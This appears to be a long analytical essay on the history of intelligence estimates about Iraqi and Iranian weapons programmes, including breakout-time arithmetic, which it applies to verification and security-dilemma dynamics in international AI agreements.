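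Layering also occurred across subjects. From 2000 an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball supplied almost 100 reports of mobile laboratories for biological weapons, all of them invented. Jervis notes that these reports seem to have led chemical weapons analysts to raise their own estimates. He does not think this was absurd, since a ruler who secretly builds one kind of forbidden weapon is more likely to be building others. But the analysts did not make the inference explicit, so nobody could see how much of the overall assessment depended on Curveball telling the truth.

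The most damaging habit was treating missing evidence as proof of concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. A CIA memo quoted by Jervis argued that inspectors' years of fruitless searches showed that Iraq's biological weapons plants were "well hidden". In 1976, Team B had reasoned the same way about Soviet submarine detection.

By Bayes' rule, the fruitless searches in Iraq should have made hidden plants seem less likely, if only slightly. As a practical test, Jervis suggests asking what else analysts should see if the programme exists. A centrifuge plant needs many parts besides tubes, and there was little sign that Iraq was buying them. Analysts can also use this test to identify evidence that fits centrifuges and rockets equally well. They thought it suspicious that Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries, but United Nations sanctions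 banned Iraq from importing them for rockets too, and it often used front companies even for legitimate goods.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure, which many people blame for the overestimate, had changed the analysts' judgments. Jervis at first suspected that it had, but largely came to agree with the Commission. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes, and American analysts resisted strong pressure to link Saddam to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jervis makes an exception for the last months before the war. Inspectors returned in late 2002, found no forbidden weapons and saw the tubes being used in rockets, but the agencies did not reconsider. He suspects that people had stopped examining the evidence closely because they thought war was coming whatever it showed.

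### Why Saddam Hussein left room for doubt

The usual explanation for Iraq's behaviour, if it had nothing to hide, is that Saddam wanted to satisfy the inspectors enough to end sanctions while leaving his enemies, above all Iran, unsure whether he was still armed. The Iraq Survey Group found that he hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. All the senior officials it consulted regarded Iran as Iraq's principal enemy in the region. According to postwar studies cited by Jervis, Saddam also wanted to look strong at home.

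There is good evidence that Saddam feared Iran. The evidence that he deliberately bluffed is weaker, because much of it comes from prisoners explaining their past conduct to their captors. A bluff would also have made little sense. Jervis points out that Iran was not about to attack, and that a reputation for forbidden weapons could not protect Saddam from the United States, which was far more dangerous to him.

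Deliberate ambiguity probably explains part of Iraq's suspicious behaviour, and fear, corruption and confusion inside the regime explain much of the rest. Saddam feared that unlimited inspections would help the Americans locate and kill him. His scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings at the United Nations of intercepted orders to remove all traces of forbidden weapons from Iraqi bases. He presented the orders as deception, but they now look like an attempt to comply. A rival that sees only the behaviour cannot easily tell these causes apart.

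### How far the estimate caused the war

The order of events suggests that the October 2002 estimate did not cause the war. The Senate committee's chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records that members of Congress requested it in September 2002, when the debate over military action was already under way. The agencies had never before produced an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole document at the time, and that the public campaign for war began before the agencies wrote it.

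Bush later said that he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about Iraq's programmes. Jervis thinks this is essentially right for the period after the winter of 2001–02, when Bush began to move towards war, although he warns that people are poor judges of what they would have done. The intelligence probably did more to persuade people whose support Bush needed than to produce his decision. Powell, many Democrats in Congress and many Labour members of the British parliament were reluctant, but the belief that Iraq's arsenal was growing overcame their doubts. Bush would have found it harder to start the war without their support.

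Even taken at face value, the 2002 estimate did not show that war was urgent on nuclear grounds. The agencies expected Iraq to need about five years to build a bomb if it had to enrich its own uranium, and inspectors were back in the country within weeks of the estimate. The case for acting quickly had to rest on other weapons, on terrorism, or on the chance that Iraq would buy fissile material abroad. That last possibility was real, but acting on it meant making a policy decision to use the short end of the estimated range.

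The best-known statement of a worst-case policy is the "one percent doctrine". The journalist Ron Suskind reported in a 2006 book that Vice President Dick Cheney had said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. How far this reasoning guided the decision on Iraq is a matter of interpretation, but it shows how a government can separate action from evidence. Under such a rule, more accurate analysis of Iraq would not have changed the response, because even INR's sceptical dissent left the chance of a nuclear programme well above 1 percent.

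The rule is wrong because it ignores the harm done by the response. A precaution that is sure to prevent a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening is worth taking if the disaster would be more than 100 times as bad as the precaution. Questioning a few scientists easily passes that test. An invasion may not, since it does enormous harm and carries small chances of causing other disasters. Treating the 1 percent as a certainty removes the factor of 100, and would justify any response that did less harm than the disaster.

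### What better analysis would have concluded

The WMD Commission thought that the agencies could and should have come much closer to the truth. Jervis is less hopeful, arguing that careful analysts using the evidence they had in 2002 should still have concluded that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes, but with much less certainty. They should also have said that their belief rested mainly on Saddam's past behaviour and only a little on new reports. Jervis compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial. It could not have supported the conclusion that the programmes had ended.

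The two views are closer on nuclear weapons than they sound. The commission's strongest criticism concerns the tubes, where the facts that pointed to rockets were available at the time. Jervis agrees that if a different analyst had handled the tubes at the CIA, the agencies would probably have come close to INR's position that the evidence neither established a revived programme nor ruled one out. They would then have told the president that Iraq's breakout time was five to seven years from whenever it restarted its programme, and they had no good evidence that it had restarted.

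Jervis doubts that the president would have welcomed such an estimate. But it would have made the inspections of late 2002 and early 2003 much more useful, because their results could have changed the agencies' minds. Analysts who already felt sure had little reason to ask what the inspectors were finding.

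## Iran: four decades of changing estimates

Forecasts of an Iranian bomb go back more than forty years. In April 1984 Jane's Defence Weekly, a British magazine, repeated press reports from the Gulf that Iran would probably have one within two years. Zenko explains in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the magazine took the figure from the minimum time West German firms would need to finish a reactor at Bushehr, on the Iranian coast. The IAEA called the claim unfounded, and the State Department thought the reactor poorly suited to weapons. The reactor did not sustain a chain reaction until 2011. The magazine had the date and the route wrong, but it was right to be suspicious. According to an internal IAEA document, Iran's president told senior officials in April 1984 that the supreme leader had decided to restart the nuclear programme to defend the revolution.

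As far as outsiders know, Iran still has no bomb, despite warnings since 1984. Some of those warnings were wrong, but others were about something different from what the public heard, or depended on conditions that did not hold.

### What each estimate measured

The time Iran needs for a bomb may mean the time to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, to build a device that would explode, or to have a weapon that a missile could carry. Whether Iran's leaders have decided to build a bomb is a separate question.

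In August 2005 even officials confused the time Iran needed to make fissile material with the time it needed to make a weapon. After a leak, the press reported that a new American estimate put Iran ten years from a bomb. The Washington Times (2005) objected, citing officials who said the agencies had judged only that Iran could not make enough fissile material before the early to mid-2010s. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007) published the estimate's wording, which showed that this date was for a weapon. The agencies had thought Iran could make enough material by the end of the 2000s if it progressed faster than it had so far.

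### Separative work and the one-year figure

Outsiders can use published figures to calculate how long Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for a weapon. In April 2015, shortly before the nuclear deal, the White House estimated this time at two to three months in *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* and said the deal would extend it to at least a year.

Only 0.711 percent of natural uranium is U-235. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier U-238 drifts outwards. One machine separates the two only a little, so engineers link many of them in chains called cascades. Separative work measures the total effort:

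separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one, so the formula measures how much sorting the machines have done.

To make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium and leave 0.3 percent U-235 in the waste, Iran would need about 5,460 kilograms of natural uranium. The formula puts the work required at about 4,800 separative work units. An IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, supplies about 0.9 units a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, which together supply 4,554 units a year, so the job would take just under thirteen months.

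The estimate depends on the assumptions. If Iran had plenty of natural uranium and left 0.4 percent in the waste, it would need only 4,260 units and could finish in about eleven months. If a bomb took 27 kilograms, as the Washington Institute assumes, the same machines would take nearly fourteen months.

A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time far more, because most of the enrichment work goes into removing the first large mass of U-238. The table shows what Iran would need to produce 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium from different starting points, using the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed. For each row after the first, it assumes that the waste has the same share of U-235 as the starting material in the row above.

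| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711 percent | 5,460 kg | 4,820 units | 12.7 months |
| Enriched to 3.67 percent | 750 kg | 1,310 units | 3.5 months |
| Enriched to 20 percent | 130 kg | 260 units | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60 percent | 44 kg | 56 units | 4 to 5 days |

These times leave out setup, such as rearranging the cascades, but they account for most of the official figures. In early 2015 Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 19,000 installed centrifuges. If all the centrifuges had worked like IR-1s, they could have enriched enough of that stock for a bomb in four weeks. With half of them running, it would have taken eight weeks, close to the official estimate of two to three months. That is why the negotiators cut the stock to 300 kilograms as well as removing centrifuges. Even 300 kilograms would have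 brought the ideal time down to nine or ten months, depending on whether the limit counted the uranium alone or the gas containing it. The promise of at least a year therefore depended on some allowance for setup or underperforming machines.

In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could now make one bomb's worth of fissile material in about 12 days. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran had since begun enriching uranium to 60 percent. Starting from that level, about 1,900 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium to weapons grade in 12 days. Kahl's figure did not include the time needed to turn the uranium into a bomb.

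In 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, explained why he watched enrichment instead of the bomb itself. According to UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line'*, he reasoned that Iran could make the fuse and assemble the weapon in a small workshop, whereas enrichment took large plants, the only nuclear installations Israel could definitely see and target. He therefore wanted a red line before Iran completed the medium stage of enrichment. The arithmetic supports his choice, since a state with enough 20 percent uranium has already done about 95 percent of the enrichment work.

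### The record

The warnings of the 1990s survive mainly in press chronologies, including The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*. Informed Comment's list (2012) dates a forecast by Netanyahu to 1992, a mistake the Monitor also made before correcting the date to 1995. The later date makes the error in his forecast three years smaller than people often say. The Los Angeles Times (2000), Dawn and the news agency JTA carried the claims listed for 2000, 2002 and 2005 respectively, the last of which came from an Israeli officer.

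| Date | Who | Estimate | What it measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Jane's Defence Weekly | A bomb within two years | Device | Wrong |
| 1992 | Task force of House Republicans | 98 percent certain that Iran had virtually all the parts for two or three weapons | Device | No such weapons appeared |
| 1992 | Robert Gates, CIA director | Perhaps a "serious problem" in three to five years | Unclear | Too vague to score |
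| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israeli foreign minister | A warhead by 1999 | Deliverable weapon | Wrong |
| 1995 | Senior Israeli official | A device in about five years, unless a foreign power interrupted | Device | No clean test, because outside pressure followed |
| 1995 | Netanyahu, then a member of parliament | Able to produce a weapon in three to five years | Device | Wrong |
| 1995 | William Perry, US defense secretary, and Yitzhak Rabin, Israeli prime minister | A bomb in seven to 15 years | Device | Wrong |
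| Mid-1990s to 2001 | US agencies | Able to produce a weapon in five to ten years | Device | The earliest version was too early |
| 1998 | Donald Rumsfeld | A missile able to reach the United States by 2003 | Delivery | Wrong |
| 2000 | CIA, according to press reports | Perhaps able to make a weapon already | Device | US agencies later judged that Iran lacked the material |
| 2002 | Israel's defence minister | A bomb by 2005, if Iran did not have one | Device | Wrong |
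| 2005 | US National Intelligence Estimate | Determined to build weapons, but unlikely to have one before 2010–15 | Decision and device | Weapons work had stopped in 2003, and no weapon appeared |
| 2005 | Senior Israeli officer | The means to produce weapons between 2008 and 2012 | Device | Iran is not known to have tried |
| 2007 | US National Intelligence Estimate | Weapons work halted in 2003; enough enriched uranium probably possible in 2010–15 | Decision and material | Both judgments held up |
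| 2009 | Amos Yadlin, head of Israeli military intelligence | The means for a crude device within a year | Device | No device appeared |
| 2012 | Netanyahu | Medium enrichment complete by mid-2013 | Part of the way to material | Iran stopped short of the red line |
| 2015 | US government | Two to three months, and at least a year under the deal | Material | Iran did not try |
| 2023 | Kahl | About 12 days | Material | Iran is not known to have tried |
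| March 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Not building a weapon | Decision | Israel and the United States attacked in June |
| Before June 2025 | US agencies | Three to six months | Material and device | Iran is not known to have tried |
| After June 2025 | US agencies | Nine months to a year | Material and device | Unchanged in May 2026 |

Every unconditional forecast whose date has passed predicted an Iranian bomb too early. The forecasters were right, though, that Iran was hiding something. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan helped its programme at least twice, in the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, without American intelligence noticing. IAEA inspectors visited sites of their choice in 1992 and reported that everything they saw was consistent with peaceful use. The enrichment plant at Natanz became public only in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed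 it. For most of this period, outsiders expected a bomb too soon and knew too little about the programme that might produce one.

People tended to drop the conditions when they repeated a forecast. In 1995 an Israeli official said that Iran would have a device in about five years "if Iran is not interrupted in this program by some foreign power". The Independent reported at the time that officials thought Iran was "perhaps five years" from nuclear arms. In 2012 Informed Comment listed the claim as a prediction of a bomb by 2000. The French researcher Bruno Tertrais was more careful in 2002, giving Iran five to ten years, and only if it decided it wanted a bomb. His estimate cannot be checked unless Iran makes that decision.

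The American estimate of five to ten years stayed the same from the mid-1990s until 2005. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, quote an observer who called it a "rolling estimate". An estimate that doesn't change can stay correct if the state never starts, but Iran was working on enrichment throughout and on weapons until 2003, so its breakout time should have fallen. Either the American agencies began with too short an estimate or Iran had more technical trouble than they expected. They still saw significant problems at Natanz in 2007.

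Israeli and American analysts looked at the same raw data, according to The Forward, yet Israeli dates for an Iranian bomb were usually much earlier. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, explained that people who might be bombed don't want to take chances, so they look at the worst scenario. The former inspector David Albright thought the Israeli assessments were based on honest technical work, but observed that Iran was "always one year away". Israeli officials were planning for the worst case, but they often announced the planning estimate to the public as a prediction. The Forward reports that Israeli intelligence announced a "point of no return" almost every year, and some observers thought this eroded its credibility.

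Many of the shortest estimates assumed foreign help. *As Crisis Brews, Iran Hits Bumps on Atomic Path* (Broad and Sanger, 2006) reported that by March 2006 published estimates ranged from a few months to about 15 years. A commentary from the American Foreign Policy Council allowed that five to ten years might be technically correct but called the measure deeply flawed, partly because a country does not have to make its nuclear weapons at home. In 2007 the agencies said they could not rule out that Iran had bought a weapon or enough material for one. They also judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough material, so readers could tell how seriously to take the possibility.

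The 2007 estimate has the best record in the table. The agencies had tightened their procedures after the failure on Iraq, and they judged material, weapons work and intentions separately. They thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. By April 2015, the White House said Iran could do so within two to three months. The agencies also judged that Iran had halted its secret weapons work in 2003. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, found that later information tended to confirm this, and senior officials repeated the main findings until at least early 2012.

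In June 2007, US intelligence agencies had an almost final draft repeating their 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons when new intelligence led them to reassess. In 2005 they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build weapons, and in 2007 they were highly confident that it had stopped its weapons program in 2003. They had been more accurate about Iran's technical capability than about its leaders' intentions. Their dates for when Iran could have enough fissile material for a weapon barely changed between the two estimates.

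### Warnings that may have changed the outcome

Some of the failed warnings about Iran may have been self-defeating, meaning that people acted on them and thereby prevented what they predicted. In 1997 The Christian Science Monitor reported that American pressure on Iran's suppliers had delayed its suspected timetable, and that experts now thought a bomb unlikely for eight or ten years. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. The 2015 nuclear deal then lengthened the breakout time.

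The evidence is strongest for the halt of 2003, which the American agencies attributed with high confidence mainly to international scrutiny and pressure. Goodman and Bowen list several sources of that pressure: the IAEA was finding undeclared work, the Europeans had made a trade agreement conditional on resolving the nuclear issue, and Russia had announced a year's delay at Bushehr. The American invasion of Iraq probably frightened Tehran too. But it also removed Saddam Hussein, whose war against Iran had been one reason it restarted its weapons programme. His removal gave Tehran a reason to stop that had nothing to do with warnings about Iran.

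Even the pressure on Iran was mostly a response to discoveries. Forecasts of when Iran would have a bomb had circulated since 1984, but the 2003 crisis began when outsiders learned of nuclear facilities that Iran had not declared. This suggests that finding hidden sites slowed Iran more than the forecasts did.

To argue that a forecast failed because the warning worked, the forecaster needs evidence that Iran was on course to meet the date, that governments acted because of the warning, and that their action caused the delay. The Jane's forecast fails the first condition, because the reactor behind its two-year estimate took another 27 years to start running. The Israeli official of 1995 has a better claim, having stated the exception in advance. Netanyahu's claim is stronger still, because he said that Iran would back down if it faced a red line. Iran did stop short of the line, although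 sanctions and negotiations were also at work.

A reassuring finding that pressure has worked can also make it harder to apply more. In 2007, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", which they defined in a footnote to exclude its declared enrichment, the main target of American sanctions policy. Most readers noticed only the halt. President Bush said the estimate "had a big impact—and not a good one". Goodman and Bowen think it removed the grounds for military action for the time being but probably weakened efforts to make Iran suspend enrichment.

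### After the strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 Gabbard told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. At about this time the American agencies believed Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The two judgments were consistent, because the first was about what Iran had decided and the second about what it could do. Israel and the United States nevertheless attacked in June, and in 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

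An argument about the results began at once. An early classified American assessment found that the strikes might have set Iran back only months (The Jerusalem Post, *US strikes may have set back Iran nuclear program only months*). President Trump insisted that the sites were "totally destroyed", and Netanyahu said Israel had ruined the nuclear programme (Fortune, 2025). Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. The wrecked plants are good evidence that Iran had lost most of its enrichment capacity, but it may have needed very little. A hidden plant with 700 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich enough 60 percent uranium to weapons grade for a weapon in about a month.

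By the IAEA's count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors have not been able to verify any of it since the attack. The IAEA believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan.

American agencies eventually settled on an estimate of nine months to a year for Iran to produce a bomb. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, but the estimate was unchanged after two months of war. The American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Albright told Ynet that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. The estimate may therefore be too short, though it is hard for outsiders to judge how much know-how Iran lost.

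A preliminary peace deal followed in June. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). By late July the United States had resumed its strikes, which American analysts expected to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026). In September a new report raised alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike (Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

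In November 2026 inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities (Newsday, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The IAEA also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan in June 2025, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the war began. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026), and Grossi said that his staff had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran was also raising the prospect of enriching to 90 percent (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*).

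The strikes lengthened the estimated breakout time by roughly six months but also made a breakout much harder to detect. Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month. Before the war, they could have expected to notice missing material at least two months before Iran completed a breakout. By November 2026 they had not seen the uranium for seventeen months. If Iran had secretly started soon after the June 2025 strikes, the estimated nine months to a year would already have passed. The American agencies evidently did not believe that it had started, since in May they still counted the nine months to a year from the present. But without inspections their estimate has no known starting date, the same weakness as the 1997 estimate for Iraq.

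The attacks may also have changed Iran's intentions. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* relays a report that by June 2026 Western officials thought Iran more likely to pursue a weapon covertly than before the first strikes. This is a second-hand account of an anonymous judgment, so it deserves limited weight. If the officials are right, the warnings led to strikes that made Iran more likely to try to build a bomb, even though building one would now take longer.

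### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear calculation works because physics fixes the separative work needed for a bomb. The closest AI equivalent is training computation, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. Some estimates suggest that AI training becomes three times as efficient every year. If enrichment had improved at that rate, the 4,800 units needed for one bomb would have fallen to about 530 within two years of the deal, and the 5,060 permitted machines would have needed six weeks instead of nearly thirteen months. Negotiators could set Iran's breakout time by limiting its machines and its stock of enriched uranium. For AI, they would also have to limit research or keep lowering the number of chips allowed.

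An unreleased model just below the forbidden capability would shorten an AI breakout much as a stock of enriched uranium shortens a nuclear one. The lesson from Iran applies directly, but inspectors would find it much harder to act on. Iran could give up its uranium by shipping it abroad, whereas a state that surrendered a model could keep a perfect copy on a few disks. The IAEA could once report Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but no inspector could give a comparable figure for unreleased models.

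Netanyahu's argument for watching the big plants partly applies to AI. Large data centres are the most visible part of an AI programme, while a few researchers with a new method would be harder to spot, like the workshop where Iran might assemble a bomb. But inspectors at an enrichment plant can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is. Inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computation itself to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

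Separating these quantities is also useful for AI estimates. A government that hears "six months" about a rival's AI should ask whether this is the time to finish a training run, to have a system that can do what the government fears, or to use that system to gain an advantage. Without agreed tests for the capability, the government may never learn whether the estimate was right. Peres was wrong because Iran had no warhead in 1999, but someone who predicts that a rival will have a dangerous AI by a certain year can redefine "dangerous" when that year arrives.

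Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear facilities of Iran, a much weaker state that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither the United States nor China could safely do the same to the other. A nuclear power that suspected another of an AI breakout would more likely restart its own programme, and a rival that had been complying all along would see that as a breakout too.

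## When precaution provokes: the security dilemma, spiral and deterrence models

A state that fears a fast breakout can prepare for one without breaking its agreement. For instance, it can keep chips and staff in reserve or protect its data centres better. Its rival will notice some of these preparations and have to guess what they are for.

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the security dilemma. No world government protects states from one another, so each arms for its own safety, which makes its neighbours less safe and leads them to arm too. A year later the historian Herbert Butterfield explained why well-meaning governments fail to anticipate this. A government knows that it means no harm and assumes that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's precautions as a sign of hostility rather than fear.

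*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared three cases: only Britain built a railway, only Russia did, or both did. Building looked sensible because a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off, while two railways would cancel each other out. The writer left out the case in which neither country built, the outcome an arms agreement is meant to secure.

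According to Jervis, the dilemma is strongest when a state would lose a great deal by trusting a rival that cheats. In the American debate over rushing to build a hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". In effect, they disagreed about the warning margin. A government with months to spare can wait for clear evidence, but one that expects such evidence to come too late has to react to ambiguous signs.

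### Opposite advice from the same evidence

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* described two models of how states provoke each other. In the spiral model, the rival wants only safety, so threats and build-ups frighten it into arming. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand, and restraint encourages it to think nobody will resist.

Suppose A's inspectors learn that B has stored 50,000 chips and assembled a training team, both of which the agreement permits. Two officials in A could agree on these facts and still respond differently. One who accepts the deterrence model would enlarge A's reserve and warn B that a breakout would fail. One who accepts the spiral model would suspect that A's reserve had frightened B, and would offer to shrink it if B did the same.

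Either policy does harm if the official is wrong about B. In the 1930s the British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis thinks this policy was well designed for a Germany with limited aims, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Secretary of State Dean Acheson took the opposite view of the Soviet Union in 1949. He told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a country that objected to the treaty proved its bad intentions.

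Bayes' rule shows the error in Acheson's reasoning. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is planning a breakout. B is certain to build a reserve if it is planning a breakout, and 90 percent likely to build one if it is merely frightened. Seeing the reserve should raise A's estimate only to 32 percent. Acheson's reasoning would raise it to 100 percent, because it assumes that an innocent state has nothing to fear and so would not build a reserve.

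The right policy therefore depends mainly on what B wants. Governments judge this poorly, as the American reversal on Iran in 2007 showed. A rival's motives may also be mixed. Jervis considers it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to expand or to protect its position, since its leaders believed war was the best way to do both.

### Whether it pays to move first

Jervis argued in a 1978 article that whether states that want only safety can escape the dilemma depends partly on whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to take territory than to hold it. If defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the competition dies down. If offence does, each side has to match or exceed the other and is tempted to strike first in a crisis.

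Leaders act on their beliefs about the balance between offence and defence, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before the First World War, European governments expected attackers to win quickly, so they armed heavily and hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

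For an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent to an offensive advantage is a lead that rivals cannot close. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a slight lead could grow into one, because the leading state could use its AI to develop better AI and other technologies faster, until it threatened even its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence.

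The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that an attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for any of them to gain a useful period of advantage, and add that a leader would not know how long its lead would last. It is also unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders on the battlefield. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that cheap drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, which favours defenders.

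Fearon's argument is persuasive for nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would need near-perfect success on the first attempt. It is less reassuring for an AI agreement, because a rival could gain a great deal from a lead without being able to disarm anyone. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that companies will keep announcing their progress, which they may not do during a freeze. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike was unrealistic. He advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AI, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

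### Telling a reserve from a breakout

The dilemma also depends on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and an aggressor reveals itself when it buys offensive weapons. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fortification, which cannot move into enemy territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

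AI chips are hard to classify in this way because the same chips can be used to serve customers, design medicines, plan military operations or train a forbidden model. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are so widespread in the economy that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task, because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's conventional forces.

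A reserve against breakout raises the same problem even if both states' AI is entirely civilian. The chips and staff that would let A respond quickly to a breakout by B would also let A break out quickly itself. Idle chips may look especially suspicious because they earn nothing. Jervis observes that governments likewise worry more about another country's railways when these have no commercial value.

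Some preparations are easier to recognise as defensive. Mueller points out that most measures to protect AI infrastructure from attack add little offensive power, and that the ability to identify cyberattackers threatens only those who plan to attack. Chips joined only by slow connections are also partly recognisable as defensive, because they can run existing models but are poorly suited to training a large new one. That distinction weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model.

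Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Moving first pays | Waiting is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | The most dangerous world, where states that want safety act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can react slowly |
| Preparations look different | Aggression can succeed, but states get warning of it | The safest world |

AI belongs mostly in the top row. Its column is much less certain, and two governments may disagree about it. A state that believes waiting is safe may build a modest reserve. A rival that believes moving first brings an advantage may see that reserve as the start of a breakout.

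### How a reserve can start a spiral

Suppose A and B are both complying and each would need twelve months to break out. Each needs three months to detect a violation and four to respond, so each has five months to spare. But neither knows the other's true breakout time. A plans on B needing only five months to break out, which leaves A two months short. B plans on A needing seven, which leaves B no margin.

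A stores chips and keeps a training team on standby, cutting its response time from four months to two. A now considers itself safe. But B sees the reserve, realises that A could also start a forbidden run two months sooner, and shortens its planning estimate of A's breakout time from seven months to five. That leaves B two months too little time to respond, so it builds a reserve too. A sees this and cuts its estimate of B's breakout time from five months to three.

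| | Margin A calculates | Margin B calculates | A's true breakout time | B's true breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2 months | 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| A builds a reserve | 0 | −2 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| B builds a reserve | −2 months | 0 | 10 months | 10 months |
| A enlarges its reserve | 0 | −2 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| B enlarges its reserve | −2 months | 0 | 8 months | 8 months |

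After two rounds, A is as worried as it was at the start. Both states can now respond immediately, so neither can shorten its response time further. If A still wants a margin, it has to find violations faster, persuade B to reduce its reserve, or start forbidden work itself. Both states are also four months closer to the forbidden capability. On the true figures, neither ever had less than three months to spare.

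The spiral continues because a reserve shortens a state's breakout time by as much as it shortens its response time. If it shortened breakout time by only half as much, A would cut its response time by two months, B by one, A by another half month, and so on, with the cuts shrinking toward totals of about 2.7 months for A and 1.3 for B. This matches Jervis's point that competition settles down when a step increases one side's security more than it reduces the other's.

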